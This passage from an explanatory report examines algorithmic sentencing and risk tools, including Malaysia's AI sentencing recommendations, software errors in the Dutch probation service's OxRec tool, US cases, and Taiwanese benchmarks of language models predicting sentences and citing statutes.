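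Sukerdi argued on appeal that the ten months the tool recommended were excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. Such an appeal examines the magistrate's reasoning about one defendant, so a fault in the tool could affect many cases without any appeal court seeing the pattern.

### How often judges followed the tool

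The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, studied the tool in 2020. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that the institute found judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed, all of which concerned rape or drug possession. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave harsher ones because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter enough.

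Judges departed from two recommendations in three, so they were not accepting them blindly. But this also means that the tool, which only makes predictions from past sentences, usually failed to predict what the judge would do. The departures could reflect healthy independence, poor recommendations or both.

The courts would need to know the size and direction of each departure to tell these apart. If judges departed by a month or two in both directions, the tool would be roughly right on average, but its form would be missing some relevant facts. If most departures went the same way, the recommendations would be consistently too high or too low. Recording the reason for each departure would also show which missing facts came up most often.

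Even then, the records would be an imperfect test of the tool, because the judges had already seen its recommendations. A magistrate who would have chosen seven months may settle on nine after seeing a recommendation of ten, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is. A cleaner test would hide the tool's output until the magistrate has decided, then compare it with the sentence.

The institute also thought that training data from 2014 to 2019 was "somewhat limited" compared with the large databases used elsewhere. Siah, the Sarawak lawyer, complained that the courts did not update it often enough. But updating is risky because new cases include sentences that the tool influenced. If magistrates often follow its recommendations, later versions will learn partly from them, and an error could become part of the normal sentence for the offence.

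### Taking out race

Sarawak Information Systems removed race from the algorithm to reduce the risk of bias. The institute called such steps valuable but said they did not make the system perfect. One reason is that other inputs can carry some of the same information.

Suppose that past courts gave members of group A 12 months and members of group B ten months for the same conduct. The groups are the same size, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B are unemployed. A model that sees employment but not race learns the average for each employment status:

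- unemployed: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6 months
- employed: 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.4 months

Members of group A would then receive 0.8 × 11.6 + 0.2 × 10.4 = 11.36 months on average, and members of group B 10.64. Removing race cuts the gap from two months to about 0.7, but it also creates a penalty for being unemployed that did not exist in the original sentences.

Malaysia's tool does not use race, but it uses employment, nationality and marital status, any of which could lead to racial differences in its recommendations. Measuring those differences requires comparing recommendations across racial groups, so the test data must include race.

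### The move to Peninsular Malaysia

On 22 July 2021, the Chief Registrar of the Federal Court announced that the tool would come to the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia in three phases. The first began the next day in Kuala Lumpur and nearby Shah Alam and covered 20 offences: eight under the Penal Code, eight under the Road Transport Act 1987 and four under the Dangerous Drugs Act. The second, from August, was to add 30 more offences, and the third, from January to April 2022, was to cover offences recorded in the courts' electronic system.

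According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the recommendations were still based on past cases from Sabah and Sarawak. In those states the tool covered two offences with plenty of data, but the rollout was supposed to extend it to courts elsewhere and to 50 or more offences within a year. The Star's list of offences in the Peninsular trial includes rape, which the tool apparently no longer covered in Sabah and Sarawak.

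Covering more offences means fewer cases for each. If prison terms for an offence have a standard deviation of six months, an average over 500 past cases has a margin of error of about half a month at the 95% confidence level. With five past cases, the margin is more than seven months. The planned third phase would have reached offences with only a handful of past cases unless the courts set a minimum number, and none of the announced plans includes one.

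The same federal statutes apply in Sabah and Kuala Lumpur, so the maximum penalties are the same. Within those limits, magistrates choose sentences partly by local conditions. The magistrate who sentenced Modili added two months because of the number of drug cases in her area. Past sentences from Sabah include many such judgments, and a tool trained on them will apply those judgments in Kuala Lumpur, where they may not fit.

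Fines could differ even more, since people in Kuala Lumpur earn more on average and a fine that deters in rural Sabah may be too light in the capital. In Adrian Kheung's case, the Kuala Lumpur magistrate imposed a fine 80% above the top of the recommended range. This would be expected if the tool's recommendations reflected lower fines in Borneo, but one case cannot establish that they did. The mix of defendants and how clerks record their details could also vary between regions.

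The correction for new base rates described earlier would not fix this distribution shift, because the same facts may lead to a different sentence. The developers would need Peninsular cases to refit the tool.

It is unclear whether anyone checked for such differences before the launch. Neither the published accounts of the Chief Registrar's announcement nor the later reports on the trial mention a test on Peninsular cases. Salim Bashir, a former president of the Malaysian Bar, said that flaws had kept the system from taking off in the Peninsula the year before, but Daud, who reports the remark, does not say what the flaws were.

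Such a test would have been fairly easy. Malaysian courts began introducing electronic case management in 2009, so many Peninsular cases were probably available in digital form. The developers could have run the tool on several hundred past cases from Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam and compared its recommendations with the actual sentences, separately for each offence. They could have switched the tool off for offences with too few cases to compare.

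### Consistency and the lawyers' objections

Wong's main argument for the tool was consistency. He said people in every legal system complain when one court gives a year in prison and another only a fine for the same offence. A recommendation drawn from all past cases would make such sentences more similar, and magistrates would not have to look up precedents during submissions. He also thought the tool was fairer to the accused, who could confirm or withdraw a guilty plea knowing the likely sentence.

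Mohd Nizam discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao, that judges who know what their colleagues usually impose will tend to choose sentences nearer to the average, which will narrow the spread. This is plausible, and the courts could check it by comparing the spread for similar offenders before and after February 2020. No published study has done so. A narrower spread is good only if the average is sound, since a tool can make sentences consistently too harsh.

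The argument about pleas depends on the accuracy of the recommendation. The court told Modili that the recommendation was ten months, but he received 12 months and then six. An accused person who pleads guilty because of a low recommendation may receive a much longer sentence, and one who sees a high recommendation may go to trial unnecessarily. An error in the tool can therefore affect whether someone is convicted, as well as their sentence.

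Ismail objected under two articles of the Federal Constitution, on personal liberty and equality before the law. He said that a court should consider only the material the parties put before it, and that the recommendation might influence even a magistrate who was free to ignore it. He also pointed out that the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for the use of AI. The High Court did not rule on any of these points.

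His practical worry was automation bias among junior magistrates. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told Chandran, and he expected that many lawyers would not challenge sentences based on it. Roger Chin, another Sabah lawyer, saw nothing wrong with young judges relying on the tool, because the alternative was gut feeling or personal bias. The Khazanah figure is some evidence for Chin's view, though it does not separate junior magistrates from experienced judges. American studies have since tested more directly how judges respond to such tools.

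The Malaysian Bar was open to the idea but wanted safeguards. Courts in Sabah and Sarawak had consulted lawyers before introducing the tool, but in Kuala Lumpur the Bar Council said it had been given no guidelines and no chance to collect feedback from criminal lawyers. Foong Cheng Leong, who co-chaired the Bar Council's intellectual property committee, contrasted stealing milk powder for a starving child with stealing a phone to sell online. Both are theft, and a tool with no field for motive could recommend the same sentence for both.

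Foong also asked for lawyers and defendants to have access to the tool, which they lacked in 2022. Access would help them prepare, and a defence lawyer who could enter a client's details, change one at a time and see how the recommendation changes would be well placed to find errors such as a wrong sign on the weight of a drug. The developer and the courts see the tool as a whole, but defence lawyers have the strongest reason to look for mistakes in it.

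### The position in 2026

Some basic facts about the tool are still not public, including the number of past cases for each offence, the number of people sentenced with its help, and any error rate. Chandran could not reach Sarawak Information Systems in 2022 to ask whether it had added data since 2019. In 2021, the courts' AI committee said the judiciary hoped to own the model eventually, so that defendants could see how it works.

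Accounts of where courts use the tool also conflict. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), which announces a study of Malaysian practitioners' views, describes a gradual introduction across the Peninsula, and as of July 2026 the Blavatnik School of Government lists the tool's scope as nationwide. But in December 2025 Chief Justice Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh told reporters that magistrates and Sessions Court judges in Sabah and Sarawak were using AI for sentencing guidance, while the judiciary was still "exploring" it for the Peninsula (Malay Mail, 2025). The Chief Justice is best placed to know, so the Peninsular trial, which ended in April 2022, has probably not led to regular use.

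In a speech to legal educators, the Chief Justice said that AI has no place on the Bench and must never replace judicial discretion (The Star, *CJ*, April 2026). That does not rule out a tool that only advises, and there are no reports that the courts in Sabah and Sarawak have stopped using theirs.

As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for judges who use it. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported in October that the government plans to introduce a bill early in 2027 that would require stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk AI. The proposals that the Blavatnik School of Government reviewed in July did not mention criminal procedure, so it is unclear whether the testing requirement would apply to the sentencing tool.

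## The Dutch probation service's OxRec: seven years of unnoticed errors

The Malaysian courts have never published the calculation behind their sentencing tool. OxRec's developers did publish the formulas and weights of their tool, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, but the Dutch probation service ran its own version with errors from 2018 to 2025, and nobody noticed.

The errors came to light in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report published on 12 February 2026 by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the inspectorate that supervises the Dutch justice system. It was the inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms. Inspectorate staff read the program code, compared it with the published formulas and interviewed people who use the tool.

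### From thirteen answers to a percentage

OxRec estimates the risk that suspects and convicted people will reoffend. A probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about the person's sex, age, marital status, education, employment, income, neighbourhood, time in detention, alcohol misuse, drug misuse, mental health problems, and current and earlier convictions for violence. The tool then gives the percentage risk of any new offence and of a violent one, each within one year and within two years.

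The two-year figures determine the risk category. The probation service lists the thresholds in the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Algorithm Register, a public government database. For any new offence, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 49% is medium, and 50% or more is high. For violent offences, medium starts at 10% and high at 30%.

Each answer has a weight, and the tool adds the weights up to a score *s*. The developers estimated the weights with Cox regression, a statistical method for predicting how soon an event will happen. In a standard Cox model, the score becomes a probability like this:

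*P* = 1 − *S*^exp(*s*)

Here *S* is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend within the period. If *S* is 0.70, a person with a score of zero has a 30% risk. The published weight of drug misuse for general reoffending is 0.571, and exp(0.571) is 1.77. If the same person misused drugs, the risk would be 1 − 0.70^1.77, or about 47%.

### How the score reaches the court

All three organisations that do probation work in the Netherlands used OxRec. They advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service. An internal memo from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), acknowledges that their advice can influence whether a suspect stays in custody before trial and what sentence a court imposes.

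The officer first interviews the client, speaks to people who know the client and works through a structured questionnaire on nine areas of life, such as housing, finances and addiction. OxRec comes last, and as soon as the software shows the result, it asks the officer for a final judgement of the risk. It also copies the percentage and the category into the report, which goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge.

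Officers had to use the tool for every client, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the number of judges who have read such an estimate must be far higher. The Inspectorate did not study how much weight judges gave the estimates.

### Three faults in the software

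OxRec has separate formulas for people who have been in detention and people who have not. The service's software swapped them, so it overestimated the risk for people who had not been detained and underestimated it for prisoners.

The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. For these people the two errors cancelled out, because the swap gave them the formula for prisoners, which was the correct one.

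An invented example shows how the two faults interact. Three people have the same score. At that score, the published formulas give a risk of 33% for someone who has been detained and 27% for someone who has not.

| Person | Correct risk | Software from 2018 | Software with only the swap repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never detained | 27% (low) | 33% (medium) | 27% (low) |
| Detained for four months | 33% (medium) | 33% (medium) | 27% (low) |
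| Detained for a year | 33% (medium) | 27% (low) | 33% (medium) |

Repairing only the swap therefore introduces an error for people with short detentions, whose formula had been right until then. The service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's reply to parliament. The reply mentions "some" adjustments but does not make clear whether they included the six-month rule.

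The third fault was that the software gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 for general reoffending, when the published weight is 0.571. In the example with a 47% risk, the wrong weight gives 45%. An error of one or two points can change a person's risk category. A drug user whose correct risk was 31% would get about 29.5% and move from medium to low.

### Swedish weights for Dutch clients

OxRec would have had weaknesses even without these faults. Researchers at Oxford University built it in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service also used it on convicted people who never went to prison and on suspects who had not yet been convicted.

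Before introducing the tool, the service asked its developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. Drug use and violent offences were more common in this group than among the Swedish prisoners, but fewer people reoffended, and the tool greatly overestimated their risk. The developers lowered everyone's prediction by the same factor until the average was right, but kept the Swedish weights. Like the correction for new base rates described earlier, this adjusts the overall level of risk, but it does not help if, for example, unemployment is a weaker sign of reoffending in the Netherlands than in Sweden.

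The test also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. OxRec had an AUC of 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, so it ranked about 25 of 100 such pairs in the wrong order in Sweden and 32 in the Netherlands. Lowering all the predictions by the same factor cannot improve the AUC, because it leaves their order unchanged.

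The developers suggested that different definitions might have contributed to the drop. The Dutch version defines 11 of the 13 traits differently from the Swedish data. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch version also counts voluntary work and looking after one's children. The weight for having a job is still based on the Swedish definition.

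The Dutch version leaves out two questions from the original tool. One was about migration background, which the service dropped because using it would have been discrimination. The software instead gives every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The other was about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch test data had no information on this, so the software treats everyone as not having one. An officer who knows that a client has psychosis cannot enter this in OxRec, and the estimate will be too low by the tool's own logic.

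Filling in an average is a normal technique for calculating the risk of a whole population, but it produces errors for individuals. The Inspectorate points out that the weights depend on each other, so the right way to remove a question is to re-estimate all the weights without it. The service could have done this with the 2011–2012 data or the data it had collected since 2018.

### Comparing 2.9 million combinations

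To measure the combined effect of these problems, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, just over 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice. The reference calculation used the published weights and formulas, with the Dutch adjustment. The other copied the service's version, including the swapped formulas, the wrong drug weight and the two missing traits. The Inspectorate then compared the probabilities and the risk categories.

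This kind of exhaustive comparison is possible because the form allows only a limited number of answers. It could not be done for a model that reads free text. The comparison finds every input for which the software's result differs from the reference, without using data about real people or waiting to see whether anyone reoffends.

| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same category in both calculations | 78.8% | 94.2% |
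| Service's category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Service's category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Combinations with the probability too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average error where too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error where too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | over 15 points | about 5 points |

Errors were smaller for violent offences because the two formulas differ less there, so swapping them has less effect.

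The percentages are shares of combinations, not of clients. Each combination appears once in the list, whether it describes thousands of the service's clients or none. Half the combinations describe women, for instance, although men commit most crimes. To find the share of clients who got the wrong category, the Inspectorate would have had to count how often each combination occurred in practice.

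The mix of combinations may explain why most of the errors were underestimates. Three of the form's four options for time in detention are six months or longer, so if the Inspectorate's list treats the options equally, three-quarters of the combinations describe people detained for at least six months. The swap lowered the estimated risk for this group, and the comparison found underestimates in 75% of combinations. The match may be a coincidence, since the missing mental illness and the drug weight also lowered the estimates. The service's actual clients include suspects and convicted people who have never been in prison, and the swap raised their estimated risk. If they are the majority, most of the real errors may have been overestimates.

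The 21% also combines causes that call for different remedies. Part of it comes from leaving out migration background, which the reference calculation includes but a lawful version of the tool could not use. The service should therefore not have corrected that part by adding the trait. The Inspectorate could have separated the causes by adding one fault at a time to the reference calculation, but the published figures give only the total. The ministry's reply to parliament nevertheless attributes all of it to faults in the implementation.

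Public statements went further. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), said the swapped formulas had affected "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. This rounds 21% up and treats a share of combinations as a share of real reports. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) states that the system gets it wrong 20% of the time, which suggests that one in five of its forecasts was false. The comparison measured how far the software was from the published formula, not whether its forecasts were correct, and nobody has checked whether the people concerned reoffended.

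### Why nobody noticed

The wrong results looked plausible. If the correct risk was 39% and the software gave 34%, the officer saw a reasonable number with a reasonable label. Officers also rarely learn whether their clients reoffend. This lack of feedback is one reason the service uses a tool, which gives officers objective information about similar people, but it also meant that officers could not tell from experience that the estimates were wrong.

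The OxRec software did not show officers the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised or lowered a score. The service uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. These add up whole points for each question, and the officer sees the points. The Inspectorate found no errors in the software for the individual tools. That may be because sums of whole numbers are easy to program, but an officer could also spot a wrong total by adding up the points by hand.

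The labels in these three tools do not mean the same thing as OxRec's. STATIC-99R labels a man high-risk if his chance of reoffending is at least 19.6%, while OxRec's threshold is 30% for violence and 50% for offences in general. Officers see no percentage for the sexual-offence tools, so they could easily assume that a "high" label means the same as it does in OxRec.

The developers' test on Dutch data before the launch could not have revealed the software faults, because it examined whether the published formula worked for Dutch clients, not whether the service's programmers had copied it correctly. The Inspectorate found that there were too few software tests to catch the errors. It used the code, its version history and the design document to establish that the faults dated from 2018, which suggests that the design may have contained them too. If so, checking the code against the design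 would not have revealed them.

Calculating a few scores by hand from the published formula would have exposed the swap, provided that the cases included a suspect who had never been detained or a prisoner who had served a year. A test using only people detained for short periods would have missed it, because OxRec used the right formula for them.

Periodic validation, which the service never carried out, would also have helped if it had checked calibration, the match between predicted and actual reoffending rates. If the two formulas use the same weights and differ only in the general level of risk, swapping them does not change the ranking of people within each group, so the AUC would have stayed the same among prisoners and among people who had not been detained. A calibration check would have shown that prisoners reoffended more often than predicted and the others less often.

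Nobody had the job of ordering such a check. The Inspectorate found that knowledge about the algorithms was scattered across the three organisations, that staff advised on maintenance case by case, and that no person or committee was responsible. European privacy law requires an impact assessment for tools that profile people, but the service did not have one for any of its four risk tools. Its privacy assessment for advisory work as a whole did not mention algorithms.

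In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, since people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service replied that the tool does not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average. This is a weak defence because, as the Inspectorate points out, a variable with so little effect is hard to justify if it may discriminate. The service took no steps to measure or reduce any discrimination. Van Dijck's criticism concerned the choice of questions, so the service could answer it without checking the code, and the errors remained for another five years.

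### What 78% agreement could not show

The officers' final judgement matched OxRec in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024, and the sexual-offence tools in 82.1%. A manager might take this agreement as a sign that the tools worked, because trained professionals who had met the client usually came to the same conclusion.

But the officers saw the tool's answer before they formed their final judgement. They could disagree with it if they gave reasons. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also advised that officers who considered the risk medium when the tool rated it low could check whether the percentage was only a point or two from the next category, and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. An error as small as the one in the drug weight could therefore affect how an officer resolved a disagreement with the tool.

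The five officers whom the Inspectorate interviewed reported that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, saved them some thinking and justification, and could be decisive in cases of doubt. Some added that they still had to explain their assessment in full and could depart from the tool. Researchers at VU University Amsterdam found in 2021 that the OxRec score and the criminal record had the most influence on the final judgement of general reoffending. For violent reoffending, OxRec had more influence than any other factor, although the researchers did not consider it decisive overall. The service, however, writes in the Algorithm Register that there is "always meaningful human intervention" and that the result does not guide the final assessment.

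The Inspectorate could not determine what the officers would have concluded without the score. High agreement could result from automation bias, or from the officers and the tool both relying on the criminal record. Hiding the score from a sample of officers until they had decided, as suggested for the Malaysian tool, would have distinguished between these explanations.

Officers' disagreements with OxRec would have been more informative than their agreement. At 43,500 uses a year, a 22% disagreement rate is about 9,600 cases, each with a written reason. If officers were catching some of the errors, they would have raised the estimate more often for prisoners and lowered it more often for people who had not been detained. Sorting the disagreements by detention status would have revealed any such pattern, which would not have proved the formulas wrong but would have been a reason to check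 them.

### The pause and the government's reply

The Inspectorate told the service and the ministry about its first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn, and the final report was ready in December. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about another 25,000 times between July 2025 and the pause.

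In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions with the government's answers, State Secretary Van Bruggen defended the delay. Van Bruggen argued that a seemingly small change affects the daily work of many officers, and that the service needed time to make new arrangements to maintain the quality of its advice. The service had also told the Inspectorate that stopping the tool would cause serious operational problems. This is a fair reason not to switch off a tool overnight, but it does not explain why officers kept putting the percentages into reports without warning the judges who read them.

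During the pause, officers rely on the structured questionnaire and a second check, such as a review by a colleague. The sexual-offence tools remain in use. The ministry considers OxRec good for efficiency and consistency, so it wants to bring the tool back once the service has made all the improvements. To support this view, the service cites research suggesting that professionals make better assessments with a statistical tool than alone, but that research concerns tools that calculate what their developers intended.

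Jessica Westerik, the director of Reclassering Nederland, the general probation organisation among the three, called the findings "very confrontational". She could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the system, but told the television programme Nieuwsuur that she thought this very unlikely, DutchNews.nl reported. The state secretary said in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) that there were no known cases of people who had demonstrably received a heavier sentence than they should have.

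That answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because the government also holds that nobody can establish such cases. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, every piece of advice rests on a human judgement that no one can reconstruct afterwards. Although the judgement can't be reconstructed, the score can be recalculated if the service has kept the answers that officers entered. The service could run those answers through the correct formula and find the people whose category was wrong because of the swap or the drug weight. It could not correct for severe mental illness, since the form never asked about it. It could then tell those who are still in prison or under supervision, or their lawyers, so that they could ask a court to look at the advice again.

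The service has promised to check the software fully before using OxRec again, and it is examining whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. According to the Algorithm Register four days after the pause, OxRec was "in development" and the service was repeating the validation on Dutch data. The government expected to report to parliament on progress in autumn 2026. There are no reports so far that the tool is back in use. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) consider it unsettled whether OxRec counts as AI under EU law.

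### PATTERN and Washington State's release dates

Federal prisons in the United States use a similar tool, PATTERN, which sorts prisoners into four risk categories. Prisoners in the two lower categories can use credits from rehabilitation programmes to leave prison earlier. In December 2021, the US Justice Department disclosed that about 14,000 people had been in the wrong category. Unlike the Dutch 21%, this is a number of people. The errors came to light about two years after the prisons began using the tool, sooner than in the Netherlands. The First Step Act, the 2018 law that led to PATTERN, requires the department to review and revalidate it every year.

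In Washington State, the faulty software calculated release dates rather than making predictions. The state's Department of Corrections reprogrammed it in 2002 after a court ruling on credit for good behaviour, and the new version gave too much credit to prisoners whose sentences included extra time, for example for using a weapon. Over the next 13 years, the state released as many as 3,200 people too early. Prosecutors linked at least two deaths to people who should still have been in prison.

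The family of a stabbing victim discovered the error in December 2012, when they calculated the attacker's release date by hand and got a later date than the department's. They told the department, which ordered a correction to the software but repeatedly postponed it. The department kept releasing people on the wrong dates until the governor made the problem public in December 2015.

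## Large language models as sentence predictors: the Taiwanese tests

Inspectors could check the Dutch software against OxRec's published formula, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such formula. Its developers train it on a wide range of text, including statutes, textbooks and court judgments, to predict how a passage continues, and then train it further to answer questions. It can suggest a charge and a sentence without any labelled cases from the court in question. This might get around the shortage of examples for provisions that courts have rarely applied, because the model can still use the text of the provision and perhaps a commentary.

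### How the imbalance returns

General text is skewed too, since people write far more about some provisions and countries than about others. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models do well on standard bar exam questions but often invent answers about local statutes, lower courts' procedural rules and rarely cited cases.

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, choosing among possible continuations according to their probability. When it has to write the number of the article that covers theft, it may give the right number a probability of 95%, because the training text contains that number thousands of times. For a rare offence, it may spread its probability over a dozen numbers, with 15% for the most likely. It will often write one of them anyway, in a sentence that reads just like the one about theft. That number may belong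 to an article about something else, or to no article at all. A classifier cannot produce a nonexistent article, because it chooses from a fixed list of real ones.

Language models can also apply old law in place of new law. India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018 requires courts, with some exceptions, to order a party to perform its contract, where judges had previously been free to refuse. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 contract cases with the names removed. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, was right in all 20 cases about how a contract is formed, but in only seven of the ten cases about the amendment and related case law. Perplexity got six of those ten right and Meta AI got five.

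The researchers suspect that the many older judgments outweigh the amendment, although the amendment is old enough to be in the training text. Ten cases are too few to establish this, and Indian courts have not settled how the amendment affects older contracts, so these cases may be harder. The chatbots also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 in 19 of the 60 cases, and ChatGPT did so in four. The instructions may have raised these ratings, because they told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict.

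### What the Taiwanese benchmark found about obscure statutes

Taiwan is a useful test case because its law differs from mainland China's and much less has been written about it than about American law. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official examinations, 117 essay questions from the examinations for lawyers, judges and prosecutors, and 535 criminal cases.

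Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the multiple-choice questions, answering 81.0% correctly. It scored 89.4% on constitutional law, which has few provisions and changes little, and 78.1% on administrative law, which has many obscure statutes and frequent amendments. All 13 models failed the same 290 questions. These involved 149 statutes, most of them little known, such as the act on the organisation of the National Palace Museum.

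The models often made the same mistake. In one question, a widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million. Only the money for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, so the sons split NT$4.5 million equally, and the one who studied abroad receives NT$2.25 million. Eleven models answered NT$1.5 million and two answered NT$0.75 million. A user who checked one model's answer against another's would probably have found that they agreed.

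### Thresholds for a correct sentence

For the criminal cases, Chen, Yeh and colleagues started with 14,325 judgments from 2013 to 2024, covering more than 700 offence labels. They kept the 107 labels with at least ten cases and tested the models on five cases from each. This excluded the rarest offences, as in CAIL2018, though some of the 700 labels may be different names for the same offence. The models received the facts of a case and had to produce the applicable provisions, the reasoning and the sentence, without training on the other judgments.

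| What counts as correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama-Taiwan 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison term within 3 months | 50.3% | 39.4% | 56.8% | 4.3% |
| Short detention within 7 days | 21.4% | 12.9% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Probation within 1 year | 14.6% | 21.9% | 60.4% | 20.8% |
| Fine within 50% | 26.5% | 0% | 10.2% | 4.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best on most measures, including how closely its text matched the court's wording. But Llama-Taiwan 8B, a small model trained largely on Taiwanese text, was better at predicting prison terms and much better at predicting probation.

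Some of the thresholds are generous. A prediction of five months counts as correct when the court imposed two, and a predicted fine can be 50% higher than the real one. The scores for fines also seem to come from few cases, since they are consistent with a total of about 49 fines, of which Claude would have predicted 13 correctly.

Another score for prison terms compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, with 216 months as the limit. Claude scored 0.907. If the score is 1 minus the difference in logarithms divided by the logarithm of 216, a typical prediction is still off by a factor of about 1.65. For a defendant who received 12 months, the model would predict about 20 months or about 7.

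### Invented provisions

Chen, Yeh and colleagues sorted the models' citations into correct citations, citations of provisions that do not exist, and citations of real provisions that the court did not apply.

| Model | Correct | Does not exist | Exists but does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Taiwan 8B | 9.9% | 15.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7% | 24.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 12.3% | 83.8% |
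| gpt-oss-20b | 0.4% | 28.3% | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 9.9% | 89.8% |

The three shares add up to 100%, so they apparently describe the citations each model made. They do not measure how many of the court's provisions a model left out. Claude's rate of non-existent provisions was 0.2406, or almost one citation in four. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rate, 0.0992, but its accuracy was 0.0031, or about three correct citations in a thousand. A low rate of non-existent provisions is therefore no sign of reliability, since a model that cited Article 1 of the Criminal Code in every case would have a rate of zero and almost always be wrong.

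Software could easily remove the invented citations by looking up each one in the official database of laws. Citations of real but irrelevant provisions would still get through, and only about 7.5% of Claude's remaining citations would be correct. The irrelevant citations are more dangerous than the invented ones because a clerk who looks them up will find a real article.

The citation accuracy figures may understate how often the models cited the right article. The researchers extracted each citation down to the paragraph, subparagraph and item. If their scoring required an exact match, a model that cited the right article but the wrong paragraph got no credit. This would help explain how Claude could predict half the prison terms to within three months while getting 94% of its citations wrong. Separate scores for the article and the paragraph would show whether this happened.

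### Memorised judgments

Llama-Taiwan 8B was second from last on the multiple-choice questions, with 44.9%, and last on the essays, where it fully met only five of 580 marking points. Breeze 7B, another small model trained on Taiwanese text, was last on the multiple-choice questions but third on the logarithmic score for prison terms. Chen, Yeh and colleagues infer that both models were trained on many court judgments and predict sentences from memory instead of by legal reasoning.

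Taiwan's courts publish their judgments, so the models may have memorised the very cases in the test, or they may have read many similar cases and learned the usual sentence for each offence. A sentence predictor is supposed to learn the usual sentence, but if it has memorised the test cases, its score doesn't show how well it would predict sentences for new defendants. Testing the models only on judgments published after their training ended would distinguish between the two. The researchers compared exam scores by year and found no drop for recent exams, but they published no such comparison for the judgments. The problem is worst for rare offences, because the few published cases are likely to end up in both the training text and the test.

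The Judicial Yuan, which administers Taiwan's courts, runs a sentencing-information system in which users choose an offence and features of the case and see how courts have sentenced similar ones. Chen, Yeh and colleagues did not compare the models with this system. It would be a useful baseline, since a language model that predicts sentences less well than a table of past cases is of little use to a judge.

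### Language models and older classifiers on rare offences

The Taiwanese results do not show how accuracy varies with the frequency of an offence. Five cases per label are too few to judge any one offence, but the researchers could have sorted the 107 labels into three groups by frequency. Each group would have had about 178 test cases, enough to measure accuracy to within about seven percentage points. They also had 13,790 training judgments, but did not train an older type of classifier on them for comparison.

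*ASP2LJ*, the Chinese study that invented cases for training, tested GPT-4 on a general set of cases and a set of rare ones. GPT-4 chose the right charge in 88.1% of the general cases and 83.5% of the rare ones. On civil and administrative cases its F1 fell much further, from 0.476 on the general set to 0.186 on the rare set. Within the rare set, performance was worse on the rarer cases. The two sets may differ in ways other than rarity, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

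The best evidence that a language model can beat an older classifier on uncommon charges is still the evenly sampled Chinese test in *LegalEvolver*. A model with special training and a search tool scored slightly higher than BERT on that test, but without them it scored far lower. Pretraining on a large amount of general text therefore did not make up for the lack of training on the task.

### Confidence when the right answer is missing

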